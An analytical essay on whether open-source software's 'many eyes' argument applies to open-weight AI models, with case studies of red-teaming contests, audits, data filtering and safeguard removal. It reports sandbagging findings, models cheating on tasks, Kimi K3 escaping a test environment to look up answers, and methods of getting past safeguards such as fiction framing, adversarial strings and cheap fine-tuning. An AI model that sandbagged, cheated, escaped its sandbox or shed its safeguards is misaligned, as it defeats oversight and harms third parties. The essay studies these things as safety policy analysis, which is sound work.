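Companies that publish the weights of their AI models often point to the success of open-source software. In a 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, compared the company's open-weight model, Llama, to Linux and argued that open models could be even safer than closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024, *Open-Access AI*). A year later he was more guarded and wrote that Meta had to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

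Other companies still make the argument. In July 2026, Microsoft, Meta, the Linux Foundation and many others signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which says that open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time." Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it gains if more people run their own. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. *Our position on open-weights models*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called open-weight models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

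The letter also argues that defenders need capable models to protect their own systems. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) gives the example of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which could analyze a cyberattack only because it had open models to work with. That may be a good reason to publish weights, but it concerns what people can protect with a model. The many-eyes argument is that people will make the model itself safer, and it has four premises:

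1. Public weights draw scrutiny.
2. Scrutiny finds faults.
3. Someone fixes the faults.
4. The fixes reach users.

The argument requires equivalents of all four steps in software: reading the code, finding faults, triaging and fixing them, and installing the fixes. If outsiders found 80% of a model's faults, someone fixed half of those, and half of all copies received the fixes, the average copy would lose only 20% of its faults.

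### Running a model instead of reading it

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and a chain of pharmacies uses the model to answer customers' questions. When customers write in Portuguese, the model sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams, a thousandfold error. In ordinary software, a programmer could look for the line that converts the units, but a file of weights has no such line. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, consists of roughly 120 billion numbers, none of which would look wrong to a programmer reading through them.

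People therefore study a model mostly by running it, which is also how most of Raymond's testers found bugs. A customer who knows the usual dose may notice the pharmacy's error, but nobody could have noticed the calendar library's missing length check just by using it. For faults that show up in ordinary use, Linus's law may fit models better than it fits software vulnerabilities.

But people can run closed models too. In April 2025, outsiders noticed that an update to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show how a closed model's developer can reverse a mistake. The case also shows that outsiders can usefully scrutinize a model whose weights are not public.

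Public weights allow more kinds of experiment. Researchers can record what happens inside the model as it answers, or train it a little further on new examples (fine-tuning). Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some behavior appears only after changes such as fine-tuning, so testers have to be able to make them. They thought openness helped most with these complex problems and less with simple bugs, such as a faulty login. This is a substantial concession, because they opposed publishing the weights of some highly capable models.

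It is less clear how many people use this freedom to look for safety problems. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. In 85 threads, people discussed getting permission to download a model. Another 36 dealt with garbled answers, crashes and similar errors. Only two were about bias and two about content moderation, where people mainly complained that the limits were too strict.

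People use these forums mostly to ask for help, and a safety researcher would probably publish a paper instead. Liu and colleagues also left out models whose discussions were mainly political, which may have removed some threads about bias. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much safety research exists. But it suggests that a popular model can have a busy forum in which hardly anyone discusses its safety, much as programmers opened the calendar library's files mainly to add features.

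### From a bad answer to its cause

Someone who reports the pharmacy's error first has to show that it is real. A program usually gives the same output for the same input, but a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the wrong unit appears in one answer out of 200, a maintainer who asks the question ten times has only a 5% chance of seeing it. The maintainer would have to ask about 600 times to have a 95% chance, and about 600 more times to check that a fix has worked.

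The maintainer also has to work out whose fault it is. The pharmacies may be using a version that one stranger fine-tuned and another compressed to run on cheaper computers. Casper and colleagues noted that many people often modify an open-weight model in this way, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a harm.

Even a well-documented error may have no known cause. The training data may have included badly scanned medicine leaflets or too few Portuguese texts, or the developer may have made a mistake late in training. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that access to the training data may help explain a model's outputs. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish that data. Nobel and colleagues gave the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can make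 educated guesses like this one but have little means of checking them.

People can sometimes fix a fault without knowing its cause. The pharmacies could fine-tune the model on 2,000 Portuguese questions with correct doses, and the errors might stop. But fine-tuning works reliably only on questions that resemble the examples, so the model might still get the units wrong in Galician. The one-line fix in the calendar library, by contrast, rejects every title that is too long. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this by accident, and standard tests often failed to reveal it.

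### Where an outside fix would go

If the student in the calendar example had also written a fix, they could have sent it to the maintainers as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can check and merge into the shared project. Programmers who disagree with the maintainers can start a fork, an independent version of the project. Nobel and colleagues argued that neither works for a model without its training data, because outsiders can't predict what a change will do or rebuild the model in a different form.

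Hugging Face has pull requests, and they work well for correcting a model's documentation or a settings file. A change to the weights is much harder to accept. Fine-tuning can alter billions of numbers at once, and a maintainer can't read them to see what else has changed. Two fixes that each work alone may also interfere with each other when combined.

The pharmacies can keep using their own fine-tuned version, which is a limited fork. But they have to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests when the developer releases a better model, whereas a company that maintains its own copy of the calendar library can usually carry a one-line fix over to the next version in minutes. Nobel and colleagues concluded that companies that find a flaw in an open-weight model may have to ask the original developer to deal with it, as they would with a closed model.

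The closest thing to a pull request is probably the set of 2,000 examples. The pharmacies could send it to the developer, who could include it in the next model's training. This could work well, but only the developer can decide to do it. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that the median model on Hugging Face had a single author. Many of those models are hobby projects, and a large team may upload its work through one account, so the figure is only weak evidence that models rarely have the shared maintenance that open-source projects are known for.

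Developers have to make some of the most durable fixes before they train the model. Casper and colleagues reviewed research on removing dangerous material, such as texts about biological weapons, from the training data. Models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have typically failed within a few hundred steps when other researchers tested them. Outsiders can show on a small model of their own that filtering works, but they can't filter the data of a model someone else has already trained.

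If the developer publishes a corrected model, the copies people have already downloaded do not change. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because it ran on the company's computers, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Users of open-source software also often fail to install updates. But many programs update themselves, while a company that switches to a new model has to retest everything it built on the old one.

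### Errors that users want fixed and safeguards that some want removed

The pharmacies want the dose error fixed. Now suppose the same model refuses to write malicious software, but someone can trick it into doing so by presenting the request as part of a film script. A tester reports the trick, and the developer publishes a new version that resists it.

Suppose 1,000 people and companies run copies of the model, and ten of them want malicious software. The new version corrects the doses and improves the safeguard, and 900 users install it. The dose error disappears from 90% of the copies, but the ten who want malicious software will be among the 100 who keep the old version, so the improved safeguard prevents none of their attacks.

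Outsiders do modify open-weight models and share the results, but many of these changes make the models less safe. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing a model's safeguards at less than $200. Sometimes it costs nothing. Seger and colleagues noted that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting one line of code.

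Seger and colleagues explained the difference by what users gain from an update. A security update for ordinary software protects the person who installs it, while a safety update for a model often removes a capability. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art, for example, has a reason to refuse such an update. Some phone owners similarly avoid software updates that would close a flaw they use to unlock their phones, but such cases are exceptions. Software updates have a good record mostly because users wanted the fixes.

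Some safeguards have the support of whoever runs the model. If a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the pharmacy wants a careful answer, and the customer can't alter the pharmacy's copy. The comparison therefore depends on whether the person who controls the copy wants the fix.

| Fault | Who suffers | Does whoever runs the copy want the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in Portuguese | The pharmacy's customers | Yes |
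| Harmful answer to a suicidal customer | The pharmacy's customers | Yes, in most cases |
| Help with malicious software | Strangers | No, if they want to use it |

The software precedent supports the many-eyes argument fairly well for the faults in the first two rows and poorly for the one in the last. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) came to a similar view in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which examines when publishing knowledge useful to attackers helps defenders more. Publication does less harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. It does more good if many people start looking for a solution, a good one exists, and it spreads easily.

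Software flaws fit these criteria well. Attackers can often find them on their own, a patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Someone with the key to one office could use it to work out the master key for the whole building, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system.

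Shevlane and Dafoe expected the misuse of AI to resemble the locks more often than the software. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. That attack works because people trust a voice they know, and programmers can't patch that trust. Shevlane and Dafoe called their conclusion tentative, and they wrote when the main worry was GPT-2, an early text generator. They treated accidental harm separately because other researchers can repair the technology itself after publication. The dose error is an example of accidental harm.

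Anderson's balance between attackers and defenders depended on flaws being fixed quickly, but no fix exists for a safeguard that attackers can remove from their own copies of a model.

Developers can answer that attackers already have similar models. Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released a model called Inkling, concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

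The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched with other companies in July 2026, also accepts that people can strip a model's safeguards. It argues in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* that closed models don't stop determined attackers either, and that developers should combine openness with strong safeguards, careful evaluation and "rapid remediation." Rapid remediation would help the pharmacies a great deal, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who keeps an old copy of the model.

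### What supporters of open weights can answer

Finding a flaw in a model can be useful even if nobody repairs that model. Researchers who learn why a safeguard fails can publish their findings, and every developer can use them in the next model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced ones. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used open models to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Attackers could learn from this too, but the companies learned of a weakness they could work on.

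Developers can let outsiders test a model without publishing it. Thinking Machines Lab had four outside organizations test Inkling before its release. But the developer chooses the testers and decides what they may do, which is a common complaint about closed models. Public weights let people test a model even if no company would have thought to invite them. This is probably the best argument for public weights, and it doesn't depend on pull requests or updates. This wider access supports the premise that scrutiny finds faults, and it gives future models a better chance of avoiding them.

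Companies that use a model have their own reasons to test it. Nobel and colleagues list Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash among the users of Llama, for work such as customer service and document review. A bank may lose money if its chatbot misstates an interest rate, so it can justify paying for tests, as Google and Red Hat can for the Linux kernel. But these tests cover only the bank's own uses of the model, and employees run them rather than volunteers.

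The bank also has less reason to share a fix than a company that repairs open-source software. As Raymond pointed out, sharing a software fix saves the company from having to fit it into every new release. But if the developer can't merge a fix to the weights, the bank has to redo that work for every new model, whether or not it shares the fix. The bank may still gain from sharing its test questions, since the developer could use them to avoid the same problem in the next model. But questions based on real customers' conversations may be confidential.

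Fully open models avoid several of these problems. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves the name "open source" for models whose developers also release the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. The organization promotes this definition, so its preference for such models is expected, but it gives a good example. Researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, and observed how the model memorized or forgot it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

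With a model like Olmo, the pharmacies could search the training data for badly scanned leaflets. They could also start a real fork, if they could afford to train it. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest version of Llama 2, from 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while answering one long question cost a few cents at most. Many volunteers can afford to look for a fault in such a model, and some could trace its cause, but hardly any could afford to retrain the whole model to remove the fault. They would still depend on the developer or a wealthy sponsor to retrain it, though fine-tuning is far cheaper and may be enough to fix many errors.

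AI agents could do much of the work that now discourages people. One agent could ask the pharmacy's question 600 times, compare each answer with a medical reference and write the report. Others could search the training data for a cause or draft the 2,000 corrected examples. According to SecurityWeek, the Open Secure AI Alliance already has a tool from Microsoft in which agents find software bugs, debate them and check whether attackers could exploit them. If such tools also worked for faults in models, they could reduce the shortage of people to do triage, which became the bottleneck for software in 2026.

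This is more likely for some faults than for others. A drug dose is either right or wrong, so an agent can check thousands of answers about doses without help. Whether a model refuses too many questions about drugs is partly a matter of judgment, and a pharmacist and a parent may disagree. Even with agents, a developer still has to accept the fix and pay for the training. Agents would also be just as useful to someone who wanted to remove the safeguards, and that person would need nobody's approval and would have only one copy to change.

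## Who has done outside safety work on open-weight models

Outsiders have tested open-weight models for harmful behavior, looked for its causes and built remedies. Ten documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show who did this work, who paid for it and whether the models changed. The cases are not a representative sample, so they can't show what share of the work volunteers do. Unpaid work is easy to miss because companies and government agencies announce their tests, while a volunteer may only mention a result in a forum.

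### A contest to find faults in gpt-oss

OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and at the same time started a contest with a $500,000 prize fund to find new faults in gpt-oss-20b. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI wanted hobbyists to take part as well as researchers and developers. The smaller model runs on most computers with 16 GB of memory, so people could experiment with it at home.

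More than 5,900 people signed up for OpenAI's red-teaming challenge and over 600 teams competed, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Shuo Chen, a researcher at the German institute MCML, led a team that reached the top 20. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems, was one of the ten winners. Both teams probably did much of the work as part of their jobs.

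The clearest volunteer among the ten cases is ndurner, a blogger who entered the contest alone. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner wrote that more than 600 submissions came in "despite slim odds of winning." Ten won, or less than 2%. The prize fund averaged about $830 per submission, which is about $21 an hour if an average entry took 40 hours, but nearly everyone got nothing.

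The jury gave the blogger an honorable mention, which apparently carried no money. ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* explained that the entry built on earlier research and expanded its experiments. The entry reported that gpt-oss-20b did not reliably follow the intended ranking of instructions, in which a developer's rules outrank a user's wishes. The jury was most interested in evidence of sandbagging, which here means performing below one's ability when the input looks like a test. Such behavior makes every other test less trustworthy. If the pharmacies' model mixed up units when serving real customers but never during a formal test, the pharmacies would approve a model that harms people.

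Contest entrants who lose aren't quite volunteers, since they may be working for the chance of a prize. But ndurner kept updating the results after the contest closed, when there was no more money to win, and planned a longer technical report. Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing event, some late in the evening in Europe or India. The jurors from AI companies also volunteered their time, although some may have done so during paid hours.

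Contest entrants Charles Ye and Jasmine C. recorded what happened inside the model to explain why one of its safeguards failed, which they could do only because they had the weights. The same weakness turned up in o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, which supports the argument that scrutiny of one open-weight model can help make others safer. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed gpt-oss or a later model because of the contest.

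A smaller review had a clearer effect. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. METR (2025) reviewed the plan for these tests and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. For example, one biology test had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and retested all the models.

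This review changed the tests but not the model. It took place before the weights were public and used information that OpenAI chose to share, so it is evidence that outside experts are valuable, but not that open weights are.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The most ambitious remedy came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, working with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never been trained on text about biological threats.

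They built a two-stage filter. A program first searched each training document for words common in texts about dangerous biology, and about 92% of the documents passed without further checks. A small AI model could then examine the rest and separate the worrying texts from ordinary biology. The strictest version of the filter skipped this second stage and removed everything the word search caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A milder version used the second stage in the final phase and removed only 5% of the documents there. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

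The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. The models had the same design, so differences between them came from the filtering, which made the comparison cleaner than in most studies of open-source security.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a second test in which a model could not compare the possible answers. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

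The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled one of the competing safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many, since someone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They thought the main obstacle for an attacker might be getting good training texts, because the material they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the question. Adding another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

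Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of harm. It can remove precise facts that appear in few documents, but when other researchers filtered out toxic language, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive, so removing examples of abuse doesn't prevent it. They also tried teaching a model false biology, which didn't help. All of their models were small and had no training as chatbots.

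Many of the researchers worked for the British government or a university. The company CoreWeave donated the chips they used to develop the filter, and a fellowship partly supported O'Brien. The hostile fine-tuning ran on a publicly funded computing cluster. By a common rule of thumb, training one of these models takes about 2.3 × 10²² calculations (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion training tokens). A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 16,000 hours, which costs $32,000 at $2 an hour. A few volunteers could raise that much for one model, but the study needed several models.

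The researchers published their own models rather than repairing one already released, so others can now examine what the missing data changed. They also described their filter in detail. Several AI companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

### Testing other companies' models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. A week later, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, two government bodies, UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported how well the model could hack.

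CAISI (2026) gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in about 20 tasks. The agencies also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts.

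CAISI had earlier compared Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, with several DeepSeek models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on one hacking test, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6%. The agency also found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. In its first month, the Kimi model had less than a twentieth as many downloads as gpt-oss in the same period. A government agency can pay people to examine a model that few people use, but a volunteer who wants an audience would probably choose a more popular one.

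Private testers examined Kimi K3 too. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model could solve some long hacking challenges on which GLM-5.2 had failed completely, but that it solved none of the tasks in a harder set.

One person, Ajay Agarwal, published a much broader audit in August, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). It covered honesty, persuasion, dangerous knowledge and excessive refusals, among other things, and used three other companies' models for comparison. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service and also ran the model elsewhere without Moonshot's filter, which was possible only because the weights are public. But the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so a difference between the two sets of results doesn't show what the filter did. Nothing indicates who paid for the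 audit, and it may well have been volunteer work.

The broadest effort is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It has 17 sets of tests, covering misuse, cheating and other risks, and 78 reports on open-weight and closed models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most on tasks, although two closed models cheated more. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more reliable, but a developer who sees only a score learns little about what to repair.

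Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages got past a safeguard. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, succeeded at least once. Contest records include people who search and find nothing, while a software project's records don't. A small group wins much of the prize money, just as a small group gets much of the credit for finding software vulnerabilities. In an earlier contest that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, the ten highest-ranked people received about $53,700 of $171,800, or 31%.

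At Gray Swan, outsiders find the weaknesses, and employees decide which attacks are useful and turn them into tests, a role like that of the core developers in Raymond's account.

### Safety rules that anyone can edit

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks content such as messages against rules its user writes. A gaming site, for example, could describe what counts as bullying and have the model look for it. OpenAI developed the release over several months with ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free online safety tools. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up ROOST with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

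The larger version got only 46.3% right on OpenAI's own test of applying several rules at once, though this was slightly more than GPT-5. Staff at Cisco, which sells security products, tested the model and recommended further protections around it, because no open-weight model they had examined was safe enough in long conversations.

ROOST started a community for people who use such models, and OpenAI promised to take its feedback into account. OpenAI later published a set of rules for protecting teenagers and, in its announcement, invited people to correct, extend or translate them. Outside changes to a model's weights are hard to merge, but these rules are ordinary text. A maintainer could read and accept a volunteer's Portuguese translation within an hour. Of the ten cases, this is the closest to ordinary open-source maintenance.

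An invitation to contribute doesn't show how many people did or whether anyone paid them. ROOST also held a hackathon with Hugging Face, but people often attend such events as part of their jobs. The rules protect only people on sites that choose to use them, and they don't stop someone from using a different model to cause harm.

### The ten cases side by side

| Work | Who paid | Step | Did the model or its successor change? |
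|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI paid the winners, employers probably paid some entrants, others were unpaid | Finding faults, some explanation | Unclear |
| METR's review of tests for gpt-oss | Unclear, but METR's staff did the work | Checking the developer's tests | The tests changed before release |
| Data filtering by O'Brien and colleagues | British government, a fellowship, donated computing | Building a remedy | No, the researchers trained new models |
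| CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking | US government | Measuring abilities and censorship | No known effect |
| UK AISI and CAISI's test of Kimi K3 | British and US governments | Measuring hacking ability | Successor changed, no known link |
| Irregular's test of Kimi K3 | A security company | Measuring hacking ability | Successor changed, no known link |
| Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 | Unknown | Finding faults | Successor changed, no known link |
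| Gray Swan's tracker | A security company | Finding faults | Too early to tell |
| ROOST's work on gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI and ROOST's funders | Building and maintaining tools | OpenAI promised to use feedback |
| Cisco's test of gpt-oss-safeguard | A company that sells security products | Finding faults | Unclear |

Seven of the ten cases mainly involved finding faults or measuring dangerous abilities. Only O'Brien's group and ROOST worked on remedies. There is no evidence in any of the cases that outsiders got a developer to change the weights of a model that was already public. Paid staff did most of the work in eight cases. The exceptions are the contest, in which paid and unpaid people competed, and Agarwal's audit.

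The table may underestimate what outsiders achieve, because developers rarely explain why one model behaves differently from the last. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) complained that developers publish little consistent information about their safety measures. If a company read about a weakness found in the contest and quietly prevented it in its next model, the entry in the table would still be "unclear."

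### What Moonshot could do before release

Moonshot made a safety improvement to its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that outsiders could not have made. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting vulnerabilities during training, although nobody was training it specifically to attack. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later trial-and-error phase. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

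To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. Both versions got three attempts at each task in a test based on recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%, so the cuts doubled the share of failed tasks from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Further training would have added 57.2 points without the cuts, which reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

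The British and American researchers had come much closer to removing dangerous biology altogether than Moonshot did to removing hacking. One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that the researchers trained their models from scratch, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training. Anything Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking was still in the new model.

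Moonshot also had a modest goal, which was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model would meet that standard if it remained behind the best closed models. Moonshot also argued that defenders can use open-weight models to check old software that gets little attention.

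The improvement came three months after the government test and might be evidence that outside testing works, but Moonshot's own measurements are enough to explain it. Kimi K3 had also been criticized in August for escaping from a test environment to look up answers online. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools only a week before the release, probably too late to affect the training. Nobody can credit a particular tester unless Moonshot explains its decision.

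An outsider could later fine-tune the published model to refuse hacking requests, but anyone else could undo that on their own copy. Cutting material from the model's training required Moonshot's training data and practice tasks, and enough computing power to train a model with nearly three trillion parameters. OpenAI had similarly filtered hazardous biology texts out of the training data for gpt-oss.

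### Thousands of models without safeguards

Community members have also put a lot of work into removing safeguards. In November 2025, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had modified specifically for this purpose. For gpt-oss alone, hundreds of such versions appeared within months of its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

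These counts measure uploads, not people or harm. One person can upload dozens of versions, including the same modified model in several sizes, and uploaders' labels may be wrong. Some versions may have hardly any users, while others never appear on a public site. The hundreds of modified versions of gpt-oss and the 600 contest entries therefore can't be used to compare how much work each group did. Together, they do show that a popular model attracts both people who want to test its safeguards and people who want to remove them.

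Some of the harm is well documented. Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they can run them on their own devices, where nobody moderates the results. Many other users of modified models may just dislike refusals. A novelist whose model won't write a murder scene has a legitimate complaint, but a version without safeguards will also help people with worse intentions.

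Raymond's explanation of why volunteers fix bugs also applies to safeguards. A safeguard gets in a user's way each time the model refuses a request, but when it fails, the user gets what they wanted and has no reason to repair it.
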